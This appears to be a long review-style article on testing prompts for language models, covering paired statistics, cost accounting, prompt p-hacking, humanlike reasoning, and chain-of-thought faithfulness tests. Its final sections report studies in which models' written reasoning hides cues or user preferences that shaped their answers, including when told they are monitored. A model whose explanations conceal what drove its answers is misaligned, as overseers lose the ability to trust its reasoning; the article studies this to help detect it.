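| **Wrong with direct answering** | 50 | 110 |

The gain is $(50-30)/400$, or 5 points. The 320 problems with the same result under both prompts can't show which prompt is better, so the evidence comes from the other 80. The standard error of the gain is

$$\frac{\sqrt{(50+30)-(50-30)^2/400}}{400}\approx0.022$$

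or 2.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired right-or-wrong results, asks whether the split of 50 to 30 is more uneven than chance would usually produce. With its continuity correction, a small adjustment for working with whole numbers, the statistic is

$$\frac{(|50-30|-1)^2}{50+30}=\frac{361}{80}\approx4.5$$

The p-value is about 0.03, meaning that if the hint made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

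Pairing matters here because, if the 240 and 260 correct answers had come from two separate sets of 400 problems, the standard error would have been 3.4 points and the interval would have run from −1.7 to 11.7, which includes zero. The same approach works with several answers per problem. For each problem, one can subtract one prompt's average score from the other's, then compute the standard error of those differences.

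Suppose that filler of the same length solves 252 problems. It then gains 3 points over direct answering, which leaves 2 points for the content of the hint. If the hint and the filler also disagree on 80 problems, the hint alone solves 44 and the filler alone solves 36, and the interval for the 2-point difference runs from about −2.4 to 6.4. This sample is too small to show whether the content helped. Detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% probability would take about 3,900 problems at the same rate of disagreement. Someone who only wants more correct answers can still use the hint-first prompt, but has no evidence yet that better-worded hints would be worth the effort.

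### Count the cost

A fair test counts every token the model generates, including hidden reasoning, as well as extra calls and waiting time. If each hint in the invented test took 60 tokens, the 400 hints would take 24,000 tokens, or 1,200 for each additional correct answer.

It then makes sense to compare other uses of those tokens. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested a method in which one step proposes code and another reviews it. The method solved 14 of 15 hard programming tasks, compared with 11 for a single attempt. Letting the model reason for longer solved 13, two-thirds of the gain, but used 1.57 times as many tokens as the review method. The differences are only a task or two from one run, so they illustrate the comparison but don't settle it.

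Potatmitis and colleagues tested a search strategy that explores one line of reasoning in depth before trying another. It cost far more than direct prompting and scored lower. Preet and colleagues found that raising the reasoning allowance eightfold added only 0.5 to 2.1 points, partly because the models left most of the larger allowance unused.

### Don't report only the best prompt

Trying many prompts and reporting the winner is a common error, and an honest researcher can easily make it. Suppose ten new prompts are all useless. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck, so if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is

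$$1-0.975^{10}\approx0.22$$

Tests that share a baseline aren't fully independent, which changes the figure somewhat. The prompt is also only one of the choices an experimenter makes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that the options for prompt, model, sampling settings, retries, answer extraction and metric multiply. Three options for each would give 729 versions of the same experiment.

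This seems to happen in practice. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. For most models, the published score was higher than the median score across plausible prompts. The developers may have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) relays the advice to report how many prompts failed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects p-values for every comparison run, not just the interesting ones. Under Holm's procedure, one of its methods, the smallest of ten p-values must be at most 0.005 to be significant. If the hint-first prompt in the invented test had been the best of ten, its p-value of 0.03 would not have been significant.

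Researchers can also write down the prompt, scoring rule and analysis before they see any results. This plan is weaker protection when the model is already available, because a researcher can try everything out before writing it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis for a model that hasn't been released yet. Most users only need to choose the prompt on one set of questions and test it once on another.

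## Checking whether the model solves problems more as people do

Raising a model's accuracy can make it a worse stand-in for people. A psychologist who pilots an experiment on a model before recruiting volunteers needs it to give the answers people give, including their mistakes. A game designer who wants to know which levels players will find hard needs a model that has more trouble on the same levels, even if it plays much better or worse than people overall. A researcher who studies how people reach an answer needs a model that takes similar steps. Asking a model to explain first can make it more like people in one of these respects and less like them in another.

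### Agreement in answers, in difficulty and in steps

Suppose 100 people try the jacket problem, and 60 answer 80 euros while 40 give the correct answer, 75. A model that always outputs 75 is always right, but it agrees with a randomly chosen person only 40% of the time. A model that outputs 80 in 60% of its attempts and 75 in the rest simulates the crowd better, even though it is usually wrong, because its answers have the same distribution as the crowd's.

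When answers lie on a scale, a near miss should count as closer than a wild one. The *Wasserstein distance* takes this into account by treating two sets of answers as two piles of earth. It is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, used it to compare models with surveys. For a question with $N$ ordered answers and a distance $W$ between the model's answers and people's, the score is

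$$1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

One of their illustrations uses a question about how much people trust doctors and nurses, with four answers from "a lot" to "not at all". People's shares are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%, and the model's are 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%. This gives $W=0.55$ and a score of about 0.82. A program that picked one of the four answers at random would score 0.88 on the same question, so scores like this mean little without such a baseline.

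Researchers usually measure agreement in difficulty as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship. If people need 3, 4 and 5 guesses on average for three word puzzles and a model needs 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is 1, even though the model plays far worse. Researchers can measure difficulty for people by their errors or the time they take, and for a model by its errors or the length of its reasoning.

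Agreement in steps is harder to measure. One person finds the jacket's price by working out the sale price and then adding a quarter of it. Another multiplies 80 by 0.75 and 1.25. Both get 75, so the answer alone can't show which of them a model resembles. The most direct evidence of how people solve the problem would be a *think-aloud* record, in which they say what they are thinking while they work.

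### Why a more accurate model can be less like people

In the jacket example, where everyone gives one of two answers, let $h$ be the share of people who answer correctly and $m$ the share of the model's attempts that are correct. The difference between their spreads is $|m-h|$. If $h=0.4$, a model that improves from 0.1 to 0.4 closes a gap of 0.3. If it improves further to 1, the gap grows to 0.6, twice what it was at the start. The same gain in accuracy can therefore make the model more or less like people, depending on whether it starts below or above the human level.

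Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) found this pattern across models in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios and asked which of two endings was more likely. In one scenario, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder because it isn't on the stove, but people often choose "warmer". Small changes in wording had large effects. 79% of people answered correctly when the scenario mentioned coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it mentioned stew.

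People answered 71% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, but some weaker models matched people's answers more closely. The closest match was gemma-4-12b, a small Google model that scored 61%. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, the strength of its preference for the right ending correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy.

When Studdiford and Lupyan gave a second group some of the same questions twice, people tended to repeat their errors, and some justified them, which suggests the mistakes were not just lapses of attention. A model that avoids these errors therefore doesn't reproduce a stable part of how people reason. However, the models differ in size and training as well as in how much they reason, so the comparison can't show that reasoning made the stronger ones less human.

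High accuracy also limits how often a model can agree with people. Take a person who gets 71% of the questions right and a model that gets 90%. On at least 19% of the questions, the model must be right where the person is wrong, so they can match in being right or wrong on at most 81%. If their errors were unrelated, they would still match on about 67%, because both are usually right. A common correction for this is *Cohen's kappa*:

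$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

An observed agreement of 75% would then give a kappa of only about 0.25.

Accuracy and likeness to people conflict most on questions designed to mislead people. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) used cognitive reflection tests, whose questions invite a quick but wrong answer. Writing out a chain of thought helped models avoid that answer, which makes them less useful for estimating how often people give it.

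### What explaining first does to people

In *Inducing Self-Explanation* (2018), Bisra, Liu and colleagues combined 69 measured effects of prompting learners to explain material to themselves. On average, the prompts improved learning by 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th to about the 71st percentile of the comparison group.

This result is about what people learn from an activity, whereas an explanation-first prompt is meant to improve the answer in the same reply. A model that explains the jacket problem doesn't normally keep anything from it for the next conversation. The research gives a reason to hope that explaining will help a model, but because it compares people who explain with people who don't, it gives no reason to expect that explaining will make a model more like a person.

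Putting thoughts into words can also hinder problem solving. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) found that people who spoke their thoughts aloud solved fewer insight problems than people who worked silently. People typically solve these problems by suddenly seeing them in a new way. Other psychologists have disputed whether speaking aloud has this effect, and Macchi reviewed the debate in 2025.

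Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, asked whether written reasoning makes models perform worse on tasks where deliberation makes people perform worse. They chose six such tasks from the psychological literature.

| Task | How deliberation can hurt people | Effect of a chain of thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar | They look for a rule they can state and neglect patterns they have picked up without words | Large loss |
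| Recognising a face | Describing it in words interferes with recognising it | Large loss |
| Learning labels when the rule has exceptions | Explaining draws them towards the general rule | Large loss |
| Noticing that two statements conflict | Explaining the statements makes the conflict harder to see | Mixed |
| Judging when water will spill from a tilted glass | Words displace their physical intuition | Mixed |
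| Choosing between options with many features | They can keep only a few features in mind | Mixed |

The largest drop, 36.3 points, came from comparing o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, with GPT-4o answering directly. These are different models, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the reasoning.

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), the first version of the paper, gave two conditions for expecting such a loss. Deliberation must hurt people's performance, and whatever limits people on the task must also limit the model. The second condition explains why the parallel fails on half the tasks. A person comparing several flats may lose track of their features, but the whole list stays in a model's context. People can imagine tilting a glass, while a language model has no bodily experience of pouring water. Written steps usually help models with logical tasks such as noticing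 a conflict between statements.

This makes the human research useful for finding tasks where a first step might hurt performance. It is weaker evidence that the model solves problems as people do, because a model and a person can both do worse after explaining but make different mistakes. The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. People who have just described a face perform differently from people who haven't, so a model told to explain first may resemble only one of these groups.

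Researchers sometimes describe models as overthinking, a term that overstates their likeness to people. *BrainBench* found that reasoning helped with questions about social intent but hurt in some other categories, including simple physics. It explains the drop by suggesting that the model's first intuition was sometimes correct and that further reasoning led it to a wrong answer. People do this too, but the drop in accuracy is evidence of likeness only if people also go wrong on those questions.

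### Whether reasoning brings a model's answers closer to people's

Kambhatla and colleagues tested chain of thought on a small model, OLMo-2-7B, and a large one, Claude 3.5. They asked the models to reproduce the spread of answers in three surveys on health, politics and values. Some prompts also told the model to answer as a member of a group, such as people with low incomes.

Chain of thought fairly consistently improved the small model's match with people. When the model stated the percentages itself, its match was often as good as after a statistical correction based on real survey data. Claude 3.5's results improved in only some set-ups. The small model had more room to improve because it averaged 70.6 out of 100 when stating percentages without a chain of thought, compared with 85.4 for Claude 3.5.

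Claude's replies suggested a reason for the failures. In a question about how much people know about science, Claude first wrote that men generally report more confidence in their scientific knowledge than women do, then exaggerated that difference in its percentages. The generalisation may well be true on average, but writing it down led Claude to give it too much weight. This is the same risk as with the stereotypes in ambiguous questions, except that here the first step introduced the generalisation.

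The statistical correction was more dependable. Kambhatla and colleagues trained a simple regression to convert a model's percentages into people's. The regression improved the match by 16.3% on average across 15 models, and often needed only 1 to 10 examples of real response distributions. For someone with even a few real survey results on similar questions, correcting the model's output is probably a better use of time than designing a more elaborate first step.

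The result for goal selection is mostly negative. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used a game in which players choose one of six potions and then try to discover its recipe. Players aren't told which potion to make, so the game shows how they choose their own learning goals. The researchers compared 175 people with five models, then told three of the models to think through each choice step by step.

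People brewed their chosen potion on 40% of trials, with wide differences between individuals. Even without a chain of thought, the three models succeeded more often on average. With the instruction to use one, they succeeded more often again, and their scores varied less between runs. The instruction had little effect on how GPT-5 chose its goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro had repeated its previous goal about as often as people did, but with a chain of thought it did so less often. It also rotated through the potions more than people did.

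Some changes brought the models closer to people. GPT-5 became about as good as people at working out recipes for potions it had never been able to choose, and GPT-5 and Qwen3 both showed a smaller drop between practice and a surprise test. But overall, the results fit the simple formula for two answers, because models that already outperform people can move further from them when a chain of thought improves their performance. Telling the models to act as human participants also did little to make them more like people.

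Averages can hide another difference between people and models. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people and eight reasoning models to rate how likely one event was given another, such as worse traffic than usual given an accident on the highway. For each of the 210 questions, 25 to 30 people gave a rating from 0 to 100, and each model answered 30 times.

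The models agreed with people fairly well about events that were very likely or very unlikely. For events in between, people's ratings varied, while the models avoided the middle of the scale. Gemini-3's ratings varied less than people's on every one of the 210 questions. Changing the temperature or asking the model to take on a persona didn't reproduce the spread of people's ratings. Pooling the answers of all eight models came closer, but not as close as a second group of people did.

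Kamath and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort on a sample of 30 questions and found no statistically significant change in the median rating for any question or model. Because both settings involved some reasoning, the comparison can't show what would happen with none.

Part of the gap in variety may arise because asking one model 30 times is more like asking one person 30 times than asking 30 people once. People differ in experience and opinion, but one model starts each attempt with the same training. A chain of thought can vary the route to an answer, but it has no obvious way to reproduce those differences between people. This may be why pooling different models helped.

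### Whether reasoning makes the same problems hard

The strongest evidence that reasoning can bring a model closer to people comes from games. In *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers*, Xiao and Yang (2024) had models play Wordle, in which a player guesses a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. They had each model play each of 529 puzzles 20 times, with up to 12 guesses instead of the usual six, and compared its average number of guesses with that of human players.

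| Player | Average guesses | Correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answering | 7.79 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 6.80 | 0.435 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought and expert strategies | 5.12 | 0.624 |
| Near-optimal solver program | 3.55 | 0.075 |
| People | 3.97 | |

With a chain of thought, GPT-4 played better, and the puzzles it did poorly on overlapped more with those that people find hard. The further gain came from giving it strategies that people had published online, so it counts as an effect of supplied hints.

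GPT-4 was still worse than people under every prompt, and improvement can most easily make a model more like people when it is worse than they are. Xiao and Yang suggest that without reasoning, the model's play was close to random guessing. If so, its number of guesses depended heavily on luck. Once it used the clues properly, the number depended more on the word, as it does for people.

The solver program shows that this trend need not continue. It needed fewer guesses than people, but its results were almost unrelated to how hard people found the puzzles, because it chooses guesses by a calculation that people can't do in their heads. The correlation of 0.075 may be slightly too low, though, because the solver played each puzzle only once and its score was always a whole number, while GPT-4's was an average of 20 games.

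The same researchers also tested *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which players fight a series of enemies. A chain of thought raised the correlation between GPT-4's results and difficulty for human players from 0.657 to 0.871 in the first part of the game and from 0.479 to 0.710 in the second. Each part has only three bosses, so these correlations are less impressive than they look next to the Wordle ones. Running 20 battles against each boss makes the model's results more precise but doesn't add points of comparison with people.

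The length of a model's reasoning can also be used to compare difficulty. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning helped predict which questions people would get wrong, even though its answers were less like people's than a weaker model's were. A model can apparently avoid a mistake that people make while its reasoning still shows some sign that the question was difficult.

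*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025) tested this with decisions that have no correct answer. In the experiment, 1,854 people and six reasoning models saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose which one was more likely to break a rule against hate speech. In some pairs, both posts contained the same slur, which removed the easiest way to decide between them.

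People took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, and the models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer. For individual decisions, the correlation between human time and the length of a model's reasoning was 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged over pairs with the same combination of language, it rose to 0.85 to 0.93.

How long one person takes over one decision depends on many things, such as reading speed and distractions, and averaging removes most of that noise. With about 27,000 decisions and 28 combinations, each average rests on nearly 1,000 decisions. The high correlation between averages therefore shows that the same types of comparison are hard for both people and models. The low correlation for individual decisions means that the length of a model's reasoning is a poor predictor of how long a particular person will need for a particular case.

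Davidson also reports earlier work by de Varda and colleagues on seven reasoning tasks, including arithmetic and logic. They found correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 between people's average response times and the length of a model's reasoning.

Kamath and colleagues found a much weaker relationship. The highest correlation between any model's reasoning length and human response time was only 0.25, though Gemini-3 wrote more when people disagreed more about a question, with a correlation of 0.50. Their averages were noisier because they had fewer than 30 people per question, and there was less of a pattern to find because they had not designed some questions to be much harder than others. People's response times correlated with their disagreement at only 0.31, so response time may be a poor measure of difficulty on this task.

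These correlations don't show that people and models do the same thing with the extra time. A model might have learned from its training that difficult-looking questions call for long answers. Davidson replies that many reasoning models also learn by being rewarded for correct solutions, and that the posts in this experiment were new and similar in length. The experiment still can't rule out that models learned a general habit of writing more about close comparisons.

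Long reasoning can also be a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* found that longer reasoning was associated with failure on theory-of-mind tests, because ambiguity led to aimless searches and unhelpful self-correction. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem. A question that takes a model 5,000 tokens is hard for that model, but people may find it easy.

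### Whether the steps match

There is less evidence on steps, and much of it comes from individual examples. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, collected 478 difficult puzzles from a website where people post problems and solutions. They wanted to know whether models find an insight that shortens the work or try possibilities one by one.

In one puzzle, the solver has to find a six-digit number. A long clue describes adding up the number and its five rotations, which for 416723 are 167234, 672341, 723416, 234167 and 341672. It says that the first and last digits of the total match the last two digits of the number, in some order. This sounds laborious, but across the six numbers each digit appears once in every position. If the digits of the number add up to $s$, the total must therefore be

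$$111{,}111\times s$$

For 416723, $s$ is 23 and the total is 2,555,553. The total begins with the first digit of $s$ and ends with the second only if those digits add up to less than 10, which rules out many candidates at once.

The published human solution starts with this clue. OpenAI's o3 left it until last, so it had to consider many more candidates. It then wrote out the rotations and added them up. Han and colleagues suggest that o3 ranked the clues by length and left the hardest-looking one for the end. That is plausible, but one worked case doesn't show how often o3 misses the most useful clue.

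They also had o3 classify solutions by whether they relied on brute force, meaning an exhaustive search or a calculation too long for a person. Every model sometimes used brute force on puzzles where the human solution did not, although the more capable models did so less often. Adding a hint to the prompt further reduced the use of brute force. The hints came from the website or from students experienced at competition mathematics, so the result shows that a supplied hint can move a model towards a human solution.

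A published solution is also an imperfect record of how its author solved the puzzle, because people leave out their failed attempts. The person who posted the elegant argument about rotations may have spent an hour trying numbers first. Han and colleagues note that people often turn to brute force when they can't see a solution.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, tried to turn agreement in steps into a single number. For every pair of steps in a chain of thought, a classifier estimates the probability that one implies the other, that they contradict each other, or that neither holds. The method then computes the *entropy* of these three probabilities, which measures how uncertain the classifier is:

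$$H=-\sum_{k} p_k\log_2 p_k$$

It arranges these values in a grid, does the same for a reference chain, and scores the similarity of the two grids from 0 to 100.

The score could give the same grid to a coherent argument and one that contradicts itself. The entropy is 0 whenever the classifier assigns a probability of 1 to a single relation between two steps, whether that relation is implication or contradiction.

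Models wrote the reference chains, and people then selected those that were correct and well structured, so the chains don't record people solving problems either. Wang and colleagues also put reference chains into the prompt as examples. The score therefore mainly measures how well a model follows the structure of a good example. Across eight models, its correlation with accuracy on three benchmarks was between 0.83 and 0.88. That supports using it as a measure of quality, but a measure of likeness to people shouldn't automatically favour models that avoid human mistakes.

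Some patterns in models' written reasoning look human. Kamath and colleagues read 100 chains of thought and found that 90 included alternative outcomes. For example, a model told that a bicycle tyre was flat might consider that the owner pumped it up, replaced it or took it to a shop. In Davidson's experiment, summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning mentioned secondary details, such as replies and likes, more often when both posts contained the same slur. A careful person might do the same, but neither study recorded what people were thinking.

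None of these studies compared a model's steps with records of people thinking aloud as they solved problems, which would be better evidence than polished solutions or reasoning chains that people preferred. Such records have limits too, since speaking may change how people solve insight problems. The model's written steps also may not be the ones that produced its answer, and checking this needs a separate test.

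### Testing a hint-first prompt for likeness

These experiments compare direct answering with a full chain of thought, vary the amount of reasoning, or supply hints from people. None isolates the effect of a hint the model writes itself, so it is unknown whether writing a short hint first makes a model solve problems more as people do, beyond the effect of the reasoning that follows.

A test could be designed much like a test of accuracy. Researchers would give the same questions to a group of people and to the model under three prompts: direct answering, a chain of thought, and a hint followed by a chain of thought. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the hint. People's answers should be newly collected where possible, because the model's training data may include popular puzzles and discussions of them. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their older source sentences had probably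 appeared in training data, although the human ratings were new.

The test also needs to measure how well people agree with each other. When Kamath and colleagues had new participants rate 30 of their questions, the average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the original group. A model whose ratings correlated with people's at 0.80 would therefore have a lot of room for improvement on that task. If two groups of people correlated at only 0.80, the model would be matching people about as well as another group of people does.

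Suppose two halves of a human group correlate at 0.80 on which problems are hard. A model's correlation with people is 0.45 when it answers directly, 0.60 with a chain of thought and 0.61 when a hint is added. The chain of thought has brought the model closer to people, but the hint has made almost no difference. If the model's accuracy has also risen from 50% to 95%, while people score 70%, its ranking of the problems by difficulty is now more like theirs but its mistakes match theirs less. The game designer should therefore use the chain of thought to predict which problems people find hard, but the psychologist may be better off without it when studying people's mistakes.

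## Testing whether the explanation was written after the decision

A model's written steps can look just like a person's even if they played no part in producing its answer. Researchers check for this by editing the model's text, planting suggestions in the prompt, or reading and altering the model's internal activity. The last method requires the most access to the model.

### Post hoc, unfaithful and false explanations

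An explanation is post hoc if the answer was in effect settled before the model wrote the explanation, unfaithful if it misreports what produced the answer, and false if it gets the subject matter wrong. These invented cases are based on the jacket problem, and each has only one of the faults.

| What happened inside the model | What it wrote before its answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| It retrieved a memorised answer, 75 | "This is a well-known puzzle, and I remember that the answer is 75." | Post hoc |
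| It needed the extra tokens to work out 75, but the text doesn't mention the calculation | "Shops often change their prices, so it pays to read carefully." | Unfaithful |
| It applied the rule that it stated, and answered 80 | "A quarter off and a quarter on cancel out." | False |

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also point out that a post hoc explanation can be faithful and that one that isn't post hoc can be unfaithful. They still treat post hoc reasoning as a warning sign, because there is no particular reason to expect text that had no effect on the answer to describe what did.

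A post hoc, unfaithful explanation is hardest to catch when everything in it is true, as when a model attaches flawless working to a memorised answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people. Flawless working is highly plausible however the model reached its answer.

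Even when the explanation comes first, the model may have settled on an answer before writing it. If the model already favours an answer $A$ after reading the question $Q$, that preference can shape both the explanation $R$ and the answer. If $p(A\mid Q,R)$ is about the same as $p(A\mid Q)$ whatever explanation the model writes, the explanation has little or no effect on the answer.

### Cutting the reasoning short

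Lanham and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 explanations per question, mostly three to six sentences long. They cut each explanation off after each sentence in turn, and also removed it entirely, and had the model answer from what was left. If the answer stopped changing early, the rest of the explanation had no effect on it.

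The results depended heavily on the task. The explanation changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

Here is the same test with invented numbers and two four-option problems. The easy problem asks which planet is closest to the Sun, and the hard one asks for the earliest arrival time in a complicated railway timetable. The model writes 100 four-sentence explanations for each, and the table gives the share of shortened explanations that lead to the same answer as the full one.

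| Sentences kept | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 22% |
| 1 | 95% | 25% |
| 2 | 97% | 40% |
| 3 | 98% | 85% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Lanham and colleagues summarise such results by the *area over the curve*, which is 0 if the answer never changes. If $m_i$ is the share of matches after $i$ sentences, a simple way to calculate it here is

$$1-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=0}^{3}\frac{m_i+m_{i+1}}{2}$$

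This gives 0.03 for the easy problem and 0.47 for the hard one, close to the lowest and highest values in the real experiment, 0.02 and 0.44. The explanation of the easy problem is almost entirely post hoc. In the hard problem, the third sentence affects the answer most, so a reader checking the answer should start there. These figures are based on matches with the model's own final answer, which may be wrong, so they don't measure accuracy.

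A high match rate shows that the model didn't need the explanation. The explanation may still have had an effect, just as a person who can add two numbers in their head may still have added them on paper.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On exam questions that mostly need recall, when the models were forced to answer at the start of their reasoning, they usually gave the same answer as at the end. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the same partial reasoning, couldn't predict the final answer until later. On graduate-level science questions, forced answers began near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed.

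The researchers also measured how differently the two accuracies rose with each stretch of reasoning, where 0 means they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on the recall questions and 0.010 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.334 and 0.185, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker.

Truncation works only if the model answers immediately from the shortened text. If users can't switch off a model's hidden reasoning, the model can redo the missing steps there.

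### Inserting an error

Lanham and colleagues also had another model write a mistaken version of one sentence in the explanation, then let the original model continue. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of everyone owns at least four. When the edited explanation said 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. (The paper describes this as the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%.) The model followed the edited explanation instead of giving the correct answer.

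The tasks ranked in nearly the same order as in the truncation test. How much the answers depended on the explanation had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. An explanation can change which questions a model gets right without changing the total. On a set of logic questions, explanations raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet the answers depended on them more than in any other task except algebra.

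The researchers also reworded the explanations while keeping their meaning. Accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence that the original wording didn't carry useful information beyond its meaning.

Deleting an explanation and corrupting it can give very different results. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried both on five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each model and kind of question, they took 50 correct answers and replaced the explanation either with three dots or with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer.

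When three dots replaced the explanation, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations. One task was to spot anachronisms, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone. On this task, removing the explanation changed 2–14% of the answers, but a wrong explanation changed 52–78%. Cox and colleagues conclude that the model forms an answer beforehand but changes it if the text contradicts it. Testing only with inserted errors would have made these explanations look essential.

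### Reversing the order

Comparing the answers a model gives before its explanation with those it gives after requires no editing. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the two orders gave the same answer in two models that take images as well as text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

On easy questions about pictures, Qwen's answers agreed 91.5% of the time. When a sentence contradicted an image, agreement fell to 58.1%. Qwen recognised these contradictions better when it explained first, with an F1 score of 79.2, compared with 52.1 when it answered first. The F1 score counts both missed cases and false alarms against the model.

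Liang and colleagues argue that if explanations reflect the model's real reasoning, it should hardly matter whether they come before or after the answer, so large differences count against faithfulness. This seems backwards for explanations that come first. If such an explanation helps to produce the answer, moving it to the end removes that help, and some answers should change. We would expect high agreement between the two orders if the explanations were post hoc. Disagreement suggests that the order had an effect, though the changed format could also be responsible.

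High agreement can also come from a fixed bias. When LLaVA had to match a caption to one of two images, it nearly always chose the first. Whether it answered before or after explaining, it was right about 95% of the time when the first image was correct and 0.8% of the time when the second was. When the second image was correct, its answers in the two orders agreed 98.7% of the time.

Qwen shows the opposite problem on the same task. When it explained before answering, it scored 71.5% if the correct image was shown first and 55.5% if it was shown second. When it answered before explaining, it scored 42.5% and 82.5%, respectively. The averages are almost equal, at 63.5% and 62.5%, so changing the order of explanation and answer mainly changed which image position Qwen favoured. Anyone running this test should therefore shuffle the options and report accuracy alongside agreement.

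### Checking a two-step prompt

When one model call writes a hint and another uses it, a user can test the connection between them directly. The first check is whether the hint already gives away the answer. Searching the hint for the answer's text isn't enough, because "Take 5 euros off the original price" doesn't contain 75 but leaves nothing to solve in the jacket problem.

If a hint works only for the problem's original numbers, it was probably derived from the answer, and changing the numbers exposes this. For example, if the jacket costs 96 euros instead, the correct answer is 90. The hint "the rise is a quarter of the sale price" still leads to 90, but "take 5 euros off" gives 91.

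The next step is to run the second call again without the hint, and again with a misleading one, such as "the two changes cancel out because both are 25%". Both runs are necessary because a model that doesn't need a good hint may still follow a bad one, as with the anachronisms.

| Without the hint | With a misleading hint | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Same answer | The hint had little effect |
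| Same answer | The wrong answer it implies | The model didn't need the hint, but a hint can override its answer |
| Different answer | The wrong answer it implies | The answer depended on the hint |
| Different answer | Some other answer | The hint mattered, but the model doesn't follow every hint |

To allow for chance, it is best to use about 50 problems and compare how many answers switch to the misleading hint's wrong conclusion with how many reach it without a hint.

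### Planting a cue

Deleting or editing an explanation can show whether it influenced the answer, but not whether it omits other influences. Planted cues test for such omissions. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to Young's summary, features such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers systematically influenced models on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned these features.

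Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to reasoning models, using six types of cue. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in only 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that omitted the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

Young's own test of 12 models gave generally higher acknowledgement rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. On cues that appealed to someone's opinion, agreement between two automatic classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance.

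Where researchers look for an acknowledgment of the cue matters even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a cue had influenced one of 12 reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the cue in its reasoning but not in its visible answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the cue in neither. A user who saw only the answer would have missed the cue's influence in about two-thirds of the cases. This is a serious problem for commercial models that hide their reasoning.

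In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used cues that revealed a user's preferences, for example on a county vote about resettling refugees. They applied a stricter criterion, which required the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences rather than merely mention them. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and came either in the user's message or through a tool that the model had apparently called.

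All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also when it came through a tool. The gap between putting the preference in the user's message and delivering it through a tool ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in only seven of them, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help. Tests that put every cue in the user's message may therefore overestimate how often agents that read emails and files would state the decision.

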